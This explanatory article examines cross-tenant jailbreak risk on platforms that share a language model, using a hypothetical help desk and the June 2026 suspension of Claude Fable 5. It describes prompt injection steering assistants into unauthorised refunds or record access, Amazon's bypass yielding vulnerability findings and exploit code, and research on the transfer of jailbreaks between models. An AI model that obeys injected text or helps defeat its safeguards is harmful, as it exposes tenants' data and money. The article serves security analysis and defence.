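# Cross-tenant jailbreak risk when software platforms share a large language model

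## How tenants share a model and what a jailbreak can affect

Cross-tenant jailbreak risk is the risk that someone who gets past the safeguards of a shared language model causes trouble for other organisations that use it. It arises in software as a service, where one company (the platform) runs a product over the internet for many customer organisations (its tenants). Each tenant expects its data and settings to be kept separate from those of other tenants. Many platforms have added an assistant built on a large language model, and most rent the model from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company. Requests from all of a platform's tenants then go to the same model.

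A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and makes it produce something its provider or the platform meant to prevent. Whether one user's jailbreak affects other tenants depends on what the tenants share.

### The path of a request

Larkdesk, a hypothetical online help desk, has three tenants: a chain of dental clinics, a parcel courier and a university. Staff at each tenant use it to answer messages from the public. Larkdesk's assistant searches old tickets, drafts replies and can issue refunds. The public can also chat with the assistant directly.

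A clerk at the courier asks the assistant how the firm settled earlier complaints about wet parcels. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes how a typical system handles such a question. An identity provider, the service that checks logins, confirms who the clerk is. The application then sends the question and a token proving the clerk's identity to an orchestrator, the platform's own code for assembling requests to the model. The orchestrator finds relevant passages that the clerk is allowed to see, adds them to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and returns the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

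Real systems add more components. A gateway often sits between the orchestrator and the provider. This software holds the platform's account keys, counts usage and picks which model gets the request. The provider may also run a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the classifier blocks a request, or the main model is down, the gateway may send the request to a fallback model. If the model's output calls for a tool, such as the refund function, the orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One question can therefore lead to several model calls before the clerk sees a reply.

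Much of this equipment also serves the dentists and the university. The arrangement differs from platform to platform, but it commonly looks like this:

| Layer | What tenants commonly share | What a platform can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) | The same weights, also used by the provider's other customers | A version tuned for one tenant |
| Safety classifiers | The provider's classifiers | Filter settings for each tenant |
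| Platform instructions | One text at the head of every prompt | Additions for each tenant |
| Retrieval index | One index, with a tenant label on each passage | An index for each tenant |
| Tools | The same functions, often under one service credential | Credentials tied to one tenant |
| Caches and saved conversations | The memory and storage of the same servers | Storage that checks the tenant on every read |
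| Account keys at the provider | The platform's single key | A key or account for each tenant |

The weights are the hardest layer to divide. *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps*, a guide from about 2023 by the cloud security company Wiz, lists the foundation model as "always" shared. Wiz considers a copy for each tenant overkill because the weights do not change in use and contain none of the tenants' data.

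Paying for more separation may do little to protect a tenant from a jailbreak that exploits the model itself. Microsoft's guidance on serving many tenants from Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, describes how a platform can give each tenant its own deployment, with its own web address, usage quota and content filter. The underlying models are still shared with other Azure customers. Azure also does not control who may call which deployment, so Larkdesk's own code would have to stop the courier from using the university's. Microsoft rates data isolation as low when tenants share a deployment, medium when each has a deployment inside one shared service, and high when each has its own service. These ratings cover only data, and tenants in all three arrangements would use the same model weights unless they ran different models or versions.

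### Why a database can keep tenants apart and a model cannot

Platforms separated their tenants long before they had language models. AWS's *Tenant isolation*, an older guide from Amazon's cloud division, uses that term for mechanisms that block any attempt to reach another tenant's resources, and distinguishes it from logging in. The courier's clerk has a valid login and the right to read tickets, but a badly written page could still show the clerk the dentists' tickets. Each time someone requests a record, some component has to check that the record belongs to the requester's tenant.

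Databases are good at keeping tenants' data separate. *Row Security Policies*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, describes how an administrator can attach a condition to a table, such as requiring a row's tenant to match the current user's. However the user words a query, the database checks the condition on each row before it applies anything from that query, and it does not process rows that fail. The only exception is that functions guaranteed not to leak information may run before the check. If an administrator switches row security on without writing a policy, users subject to it see no rows.

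The scheme has identifiable gaps. Superusers bypass the policies, and so does the table's owner by default, so a platform whose application connects as the owner gets no protection until it changes that setting. Policies that read other tables can also leak a row if someone changes permissions at the wrong moment.

A language model has no place to put such a condition, because Larkdesk's instructions, the clerk's question and the retrieved tickets all reach it as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, writing in December 2025 as a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers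 this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and points out that SQL injection has a cure. A parameterised query marks the user's input as data, and the database can then never run it. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, so such a mark has nothing to act on.

The two accounts agree about the flaw but differ on what a developer will conclude from the analogy. For tenant isolation, David C's worry seems more important, since a developer who expects a cure may build as though one existed. Providers do label the parts of a prompt by role, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. An instruction to discuss only the courier's tickets is therefore more text in the prompt. The model may follow it nearly every time, but the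 instruction isn't enforced the way the database condition is.

Engineers can respond by moving the rule to a point before the model. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, assume that a model may leak anything placed in its prompt, and conclude that the system must enforce isolation before it builds the prompt. The usual search does not do that, because it ranks passages by relevance, and the most relevant passage on damaged goods may belong to the university. Their condition for a safe search adds a second test. For a query *q* from user *u* over a collection *D*, the system should return only

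{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *θ* is the cut-off for relevance and *P* is the access policy. Without the second test, searches in their experiments leaked across tenants in 98–100% of probes.

With the test in place, they argue, tenants can safely share the model because only authorised text reaches it. Sharing lets a platform with *N* tenants run *M* model endpoints rather than *N* × *M*. They acknowledge that the model can still repeat things it learned in training, which filtering retrieval won't prevent. Their argument concerns only data, so it gives no reason to think that a jailbreak found in one tenant's chat window will fail in another's.

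### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By his definitions, a jailbreak tries to defeat the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it requires the application to join a developer's trusted prompt to text from someone untrusted.

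NIST draws the boundary slightly differently. It classifies a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as direct prompt injection, and uses "indirect" for instructions that a third party plants in material the model will read. The indirect kind matters most between organisations, so from here on "prompt injection" means instructions hidden in content a model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given them.

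In Larkdesk, a student opens the university's public chat window and uses a jailbreak to make the assistant write something the provider forbids. The attacker is the person typing, and either the model's own training or the classifier running alongside it fails.

Suppose a stranger sends the dental chain a complaint that includes a paragraph of instructions for the assistant. When a receptionist asks for a summary, the assistant follows those instructions using the receptionist's access. This harms the receptionist, who did nothing wrong. The attack doesn't have to produce forbidden material. If the instructions are to issue a refund, a classifier trained to spot dangerous content may not block it, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job.

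David C describes a model in this position as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but for language models David C recommends assuming that the trick will sometimes work and limiting what the model can do when it does.

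### Three ways other tenants can suffer

The student's jailbreak may work as well in the chat windows of the courier and the dentists. If it does, anyone who knows the method can make all three tenants' public assistants misbehave. This is a common bypass, meaning one jailbreak that works for many tenants because they share a model or its safeguards. NIST says more generally that a foundation model's weaknesses can reach a wide range of the applications built on it. The damage is greater if the jailbreak is universal, that is, if it unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour rather than one narrow task. But the jailbreak has not exposed one tenant's tickets to another. The student's prompt held only what the orchestrator put there for the university, and the model cannot reveal tickets it never received, even with its safeguards off.

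A cross-tenant breach occurs when one tenant, or an attacker acting through it, reaches another tenant's data or sessions. Prompt injection could cause one at Larkdesk if the assistant's tools run under a single credential that opens every tenant's records. Arceo and Narsing list tools that run with the agent's credentials instead of the user's among the standard weaknesses of such systems. A breach can also happen without anyone attacking the model. If a programmer leaves the tenant filter off the search, the clerk's question about wet parcels brings back the university's correspondence. Wiz cites a real accidental leak, caused by a caching fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023.

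The remaining danger comes from the response to a jailbreak. If Larkdesk uses one key for all its tenants and the provider suspends the account behind the student's jailbreak, that account is Larkdesk's, and the dentists lose their assistant too. A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* announced that the company was disabling Claude Fable 5 for all customers under an order that it understood to stem from a reported bypass.

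NIST's list of attackers' goals contains near equivalents for all of these: misuse, loss of privacy and loss of availability. The last is a poor match because NIST means an attacker who wants to disrupt the service, whereas here the people trying to contain the attack cut off the service.

Security engineers use the term blast radius for how far one failure spreads. When tenants share a model, this includes how many tenants the failure can affect and which of their data and actions it exposes. The number of tenants alone would be misleading, because a common bypass may affect thousands of tenants without exposing any records, while a breach between two tenants may expose everything one of them has stored.

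### What tenants assume when they rely on separation

A separate account can protect a tenant's stored data if the platform checks the tenant on every read, but it does not necessarily protect the tenant from a weakness in the shared model. Shared tools raise the same difficulty. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) survey the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. They warn that because the interface is standard, attackers can repeat one successful exploit across many systems, which makes containment harder where many tenants are involved.

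Customising the model is also supposed to separate it from other tenants' models. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and ML in multitenant solutions* distinguishes tenant-specific models, trained only on one tenant's data, from shared models and tuned shared models. A large language model customised for a tenant is nearly always a tuned shared model, so it starts from weights that many others use. Wiz recommends that tenants never share a model tuned on one tenant's data, which protects that data. Only testing can show whether the tuning also stops a jailbreak that worked on the original model.

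A permission check does not stop a hijacked assistant from opening records that the user may see but did not mean to open, because the assistant makes its calls with that user's permissions. Platforms still tend to trust the check to contain a hijacked assistant. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested tools that let the model name the tenant and then correctly checked that name against what the caller was entitled to see. The tools served all 26 out-of-scope requests that the models made. Microsoft tells developers to verify the tenant's identity in their own code and not to rely on the model to pass it along.

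Finally, serving software keeps a good deal of one tenant's data when it turns to the next, because this makes it faster, although nearly everyone assumes it keeps none. A key-value cache, for example, stores intermediate results so that the server need not reprocess text it has already seen. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), one client restored another's saved conversation state in 200 of 200 trials, before the model had generated a word, although each client had its own valid key. Arceo and Narsing exclude cache and timing leaks from the threats they consider, so their case for sharing a model also depends on the assumption that no data is left behind.

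## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

An order issued after a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. No account of the episode describes an attacker reaching a tenant's data, but the response to the jailbreak affected every tenant, including those who had never tried to get past a safeguard.

### One model with two sets of protections

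Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access to strong models for defensive security work. The underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that it expected motivated people, such as criminals who could profit from cyberattacks, to try to bypass the safeguards.

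Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and searched past conversations for patterns of misuse. It also ran safety classifiers alongside the model, and at launch, blocked requests fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

The classifiers had what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so Anthropic sets the boundary some way to the harmless side of where danger starts and accepts that the system will refuse some reasonable requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful, because a user who gets just past the boundary has only reached a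 task that was probably harmless.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they go past the boundary. A minor jailbreak stays within the margin or extends slightly into ambiguous work. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a particular dangerous behaviour and little else. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious grade. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that someone probably would eventually.

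*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model. In it, Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic presumably does not consider this a universal jailbreak.

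### From a test at Amazon to a global shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, offers Anthropic's models through AWS, and was among the first Glasswing partners. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The boundary that failed is hard to draw. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help programmers repair code but not to uncover serious flaws for attackers, and repairing code requires finding its flaws. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers asked the questions normal defenders would ask.

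Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the vulnerability. The government learned of it more or less by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the vulnerability on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

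The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

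The directive suspended access only for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. US export law has a "deemed export" standard, under which giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even within the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

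The suspension was therefore so broad because the order applied to some people and not others, but the only control Anthropic could use quickly enough covered the whole model. A platform makes this mismatch worse. If Larkdesk had been running on Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen requests under Larkdesk's key, and perhaps only the courier would have known its clerk's nationality.

Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analyst's note on the suspension, argues that Anthropic could have barred only non-US citizens if it had had identity checks in place. Anthropic would also have had to show that its customers could do the same, which Forrester expects to be harder for companies that host or resell the model. Even then, the outage would have been large, and within a single tenant some engineers would have kept access to the model while their foreign colleagues lost it.

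### The effect on GitHub Copilot

The shutdown affected customers of GitHub, a platform whose programming assistant, Copilot, lets users choose among several models. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all of Copilot on 12 June and told customers that its other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, were still available.

The suspension had little effect on Copilot's customers, partly by luck. The gradual rollout GitHub had announced was only three days old. For business and enterprise accounts, the model was off until an administrator enabled it, so companies that hadn't done so lost nothing. Other customers could switch back to another model in Copilot's menu. A platform built on Fable 5 alone would have had nothing to offer its tenants until it had connected and tested a replacement.

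A month later, a technical fault at the model's provider also disrupted Fable 5 in Copilot. On 16 July, requests failed at an average rate of 1.4%, with a peak of 30.85%, over about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that other models were not significantly affected and that users could avoid the errors by switching. A government order and a technical fault at the provider can look much the same to a platform's tenants at first. But engineers fixed the July fault that evening, whereas in June nobody could say when the model would be back.

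### The return of the models and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, with the government approving its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, but limiting access to a short list of known organisations avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown, which was that Anthropic could not tell who its users were.

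The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own products on 1 July. Copilot had it back the same day, according to a GitHub post that traeai reproduced. Businesses that used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer. Anthropic promised them access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. The outage lasted nearly three weeks for some tenants and longer for others, depending on how their platform accessed the model.

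#### More false alarms

As a fix, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block others.

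This fix affects all users of Fable 5, because the new classifier stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it first came out. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis of the episode in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an example. When its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks while preparing the piece, the classifier fired and sent the request to Opus 4.8.

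Anthropic can also change its safeguards to block fewer requests. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it had not yet built a classifier that could pick out the dangerous requests. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

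The update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests that the classifier still blocks, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, now go to Opus 5. Larkdesk's dental chain might have noticed both the original setting and the change. Before the update, a receptionist asking for help with a message about a patient's symptoms could easily have got the weaker model because of a danger unrelated to dentistry.

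#### Thirty days of stored conversations

Fable 5 had another drawback for business customers from the first day, because Anthropic required 30-day retention of their prompts and the model's answers. Many customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither, and the requirement overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's note on the launch. Anthropic applies the policy wherever it offers the model, including through cloud companies. In Copilot, Fable 5 was the only Claude model with this condition, and an administrator who enabled the model accepted it for the whole organisation.

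Anthropic adopted the retention policy because it could not count on stopping every jailbreak in advance. It wanted to notice successful ones quickly and study them, which is hard without the conversations. It acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. Anthropic does not train models on the retained text, logs staff access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

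For tenants, retention trades one kind of risk for another. If Larkdesk used Fable 5, the provider would hold a month of the university's correspondence to look for jailbreaks, most of them other people's. Retention wouldn't let the courier read any of that correspondence, but it would create a store of many tenants' text that would not exist under zero retention, and a breach of that store would expose all of them.

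Anthropic has since softened the retention rule. When the successor model Fable 5.1 reached Copilot in September, GitHub (2026) still listed retention as the default but offered eligible enterprises an exemption until the end of the year. After that, they would have to adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps automated monitoring but can leave the stored data and encryption keys under the customer's control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic does not charge for the scheme, although customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay for the storage.

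### The dispute over the shutdown

The administration's case rested on the underlying model's capabilities. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could give users access to abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

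Officials also objected to how the company reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, similarly said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the government then issued the order reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's report that officials called export controls "a last resort". CNAS, which took no side on how serious the bypass was, also says the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

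Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced nothing that other models could not. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

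These tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf, but Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

The tests are weaker evidence about what the same method might have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and no published account contradicts this. Unlike Anthropic, which judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained, the administration judged it by what someone might obtain next.

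Anthropic's description of the finding also expanded over time. Its 12 June statement mentioned a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code, but still classed the bypass as minor. In a later post on what the classifiers should stop, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, a category much of which falls within the safety margin. It classed developing exploits as high-risk, a category it expects to block. By that classification, the exploit code seems to have fallen beyond the margin, even if any model could have written it.

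Anthropic's two options that Friday differed less for tenants than the argument suggests. The government wanted Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic did not announce its new classifier until 30 June, so withdrawal was probably the only demand it could have met that afternoon. A voluntary pause would also have taken Fable 5 away from every customer, though perhaps for a shorter time.

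Other grievances may have contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos recipients after the government approved the list. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a related worry about Mythos. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. If these grievances did contribute, the episode is a poor guide to how often a jailbreak alone will get a model suspended. The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the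 letter was on "very shaky" ground.

Estimates of the harm depend on whose losses are counted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports a letter from more than a hundred executives, at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, who said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test defences, and had limited time to do so before attackers caught up.

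Forrester thought the suspension was unlikely to do substantial damage to enterprise teams, since most had not yet built Fable 5 into anything important. This is compatible with Gloster's assessment, because Gloster was talking about security teams with early access to Mythos, while Forrester was talking mainly about ordinary businesses. Both are expert opinions, and neither includes a count of disrupted customers. Forrester's more worrying point is that far more products would have depended on the model if the order had come a year after the release.

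### Scoring the bypass

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results. The Amazon finding looks like this:

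| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output beyond what an attacker could get from existing tools and models | None, by Anthropic's tests of weaker models |
| Breadth | More targets, tasks or types of attack | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | Less skill and effort to turn the method into an attack | Limited, since Moussouris described several manual steps |
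| Discoverability | Easier for an attacker to obtain the method | Low while Amazon kept it private, higher once public accounts described it |

If Anthropic is right that the capability gain was zero, only the first row matters, because scoring stops there and the finding is CJS-0. This rule builds the company's main argument from June into the scale, which is a reason for some caution, since Anthropic drafted the scale after the event. An assessor who thought the exploit code gave attackers a small advantage would add the other axes, but would probably still arrive near the bottom of the scale.

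The rule has a sensible purpose, as Anthropic's example of Log4Shell shows. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before then would have scored high because nothing else could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The company's other examples range from CJS-0, for an attack from common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

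Assessors may raise the calculated score but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the developer has no fix in prospect or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse. An official worried about what the Amazon method might reach next could try to use this discretion, but the formula would not raise the score for that reason.

None of the four axes measures how many downstream customers a jailbreak exposes. Breadth refers to the variety of attacks a technique makes possible, so a jailbreak gets the same score whether the affected model serves one laboratory or ten thousand platforms. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a score does not mention the number of tenants, but the list is open-ended, so an assessor could add it.

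The scale also covers only cybersecurity. A jailbreak that made the assistants of all three Larkdesk tenants hand out refunds would cost every tenant money, but it would presumably score zero, because ordinary fraud falls outside the cyber classifiers and the attacker would learn nothing new about hacking.

Resilient Cyber makes a related criticism by comparing the scale with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities. Security teams learned over years that CVSS scores were a poor guide to what to fix first, because they leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The newsletter argues that a jailbreak score should include what data the model can reach and what it can do unsupervised. The same technique has different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to production systems.

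Other proposals get somewhat closer to counting tenants. CNAS would score how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long agentic tasks and how many people can obtain it, though this last factor counts potential attackers rather than tenants. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a jailbreak bounty programme, includes the breadth of models and vendors affected. This measures reach, but a jailbreak that works on only one very popular model would score low on it.

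In June, a finding at or near the bottom of the CJS scale led to the loss of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The size of the outage resulted from the wording of the order and the controls available to Anthropic. A score for the jailbreak itself cannot include those factors, and a tenant count would not have predicted the outage either.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

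Amazon could raise its finding directly with Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary. Few researchers have such contacts, and official ways to report jailbreaks were limited at the time. Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, excluded jailbreaks, and Anthropic asked people to report them by email instead.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, find the programme unusually open in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

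Anthropic's separate programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is much more closed. Researchers must apply, sign an agreement and accept a grade based on a rubric they cannot see. They may not discuss a flaw outside the programme without consent, even after it has been repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to how dangerous each subject is, which seems plausible given what had just happened over cybersecurity.

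Other developers' routes for reporting jailbreaks are worse. OpenAI has a bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks with similar restrictions. Each of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either has no disclosure programme or excludes jailbreaks from it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

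Secrecy is justified when a provider hasn't yet fixed a jailbreak, because publishing it would let anyone who reads it use it. But secrecy becomes a problem when the jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a researcher bound by an agreement with one company may not be free to tell the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report against a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and give them a limited time to make repairs before publication. CNAS wants the US government to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported attack, testing it on other models and matching the response to its severity.

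Neither proposal includes platforms among the first to be notified. Larkdesk would learn of a bypass in the model behind its product when the developer published a fix or, as GitHub did in June, when the model became unavailable.

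## Whether a bypass carries over to customised and competing models

A provider may need weeks to fix a bypass. In the meantime, a tenant that has had the model fine-tuned on its own data may hope the bypass fails on its version, and the platform may hope it fails on a rival provider's model. Researchers have tested both possibilities by trying attacks that work on one model against another.

The usual measure is the transfer rate: of the bypasses that work on model A, the share that also work on model B.

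transfer rate (A → B) = (number that work on both A and B) ÷ (number that work on A)

Suppose a tester writes 100 jailbreaks for the model behind Larkdesk, and 40 of them work. On a version tuned for the dental chain, 30 of those 40 also work, so the transfer rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The rate can differ in the other direction. If 60 of the original 100 work on the tuned version, including those 30, the transfer rate back to the base model is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Some researchers divide by every prompt they wrote, which here gives 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. That figure combines how often the jailbreaks work on the first model with how often they transfer, so it can never be higher than the transfer rate.

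Even between two tenants using the same model, the transfer rate for successful attacks would be below 100%, because a model picks its words partly at random. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the models where they had first worked. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. A transfer rate of 60% to a rival's model can therefore mean that an attack works about as well there as on the original model.

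### The first automated attacks

Interest in transfer grew after *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated search for jailbreaks. The software looked for a piece of text that would make a model comply with many different forbidden requests. It needed access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open models. It obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from one of these, Vicuna.

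The same text also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, succeeding up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

In later tests of this method, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found no transfer to models safety-trained through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Even text built using several of these models at once failed on others that were not used to build it.

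In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted the method to prompt injection against agents that use tools. The adapted method succeeded 24.1% of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B, but attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Hofer and colleagues also built injections without knowing what the user would ask for, and these worked on new tasks and in new subject areas as long as the model stayed the same. Tenants of one platform share a model, so an injection developed against the courier's assistant might also work on the university's, although the two handle quite different messages.

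### From a base model to its tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a tenant's past tickets. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who has only the public base model can break fine-tuned versions of it without first seeing or querying them.

They took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. They made five tuned versions of each: two for general instructions, two for programming and one for school mathematics. They then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. As a baseline, they ran Zou and colleagues' method on each base model and tried the resulting prompts on its tuned versions.

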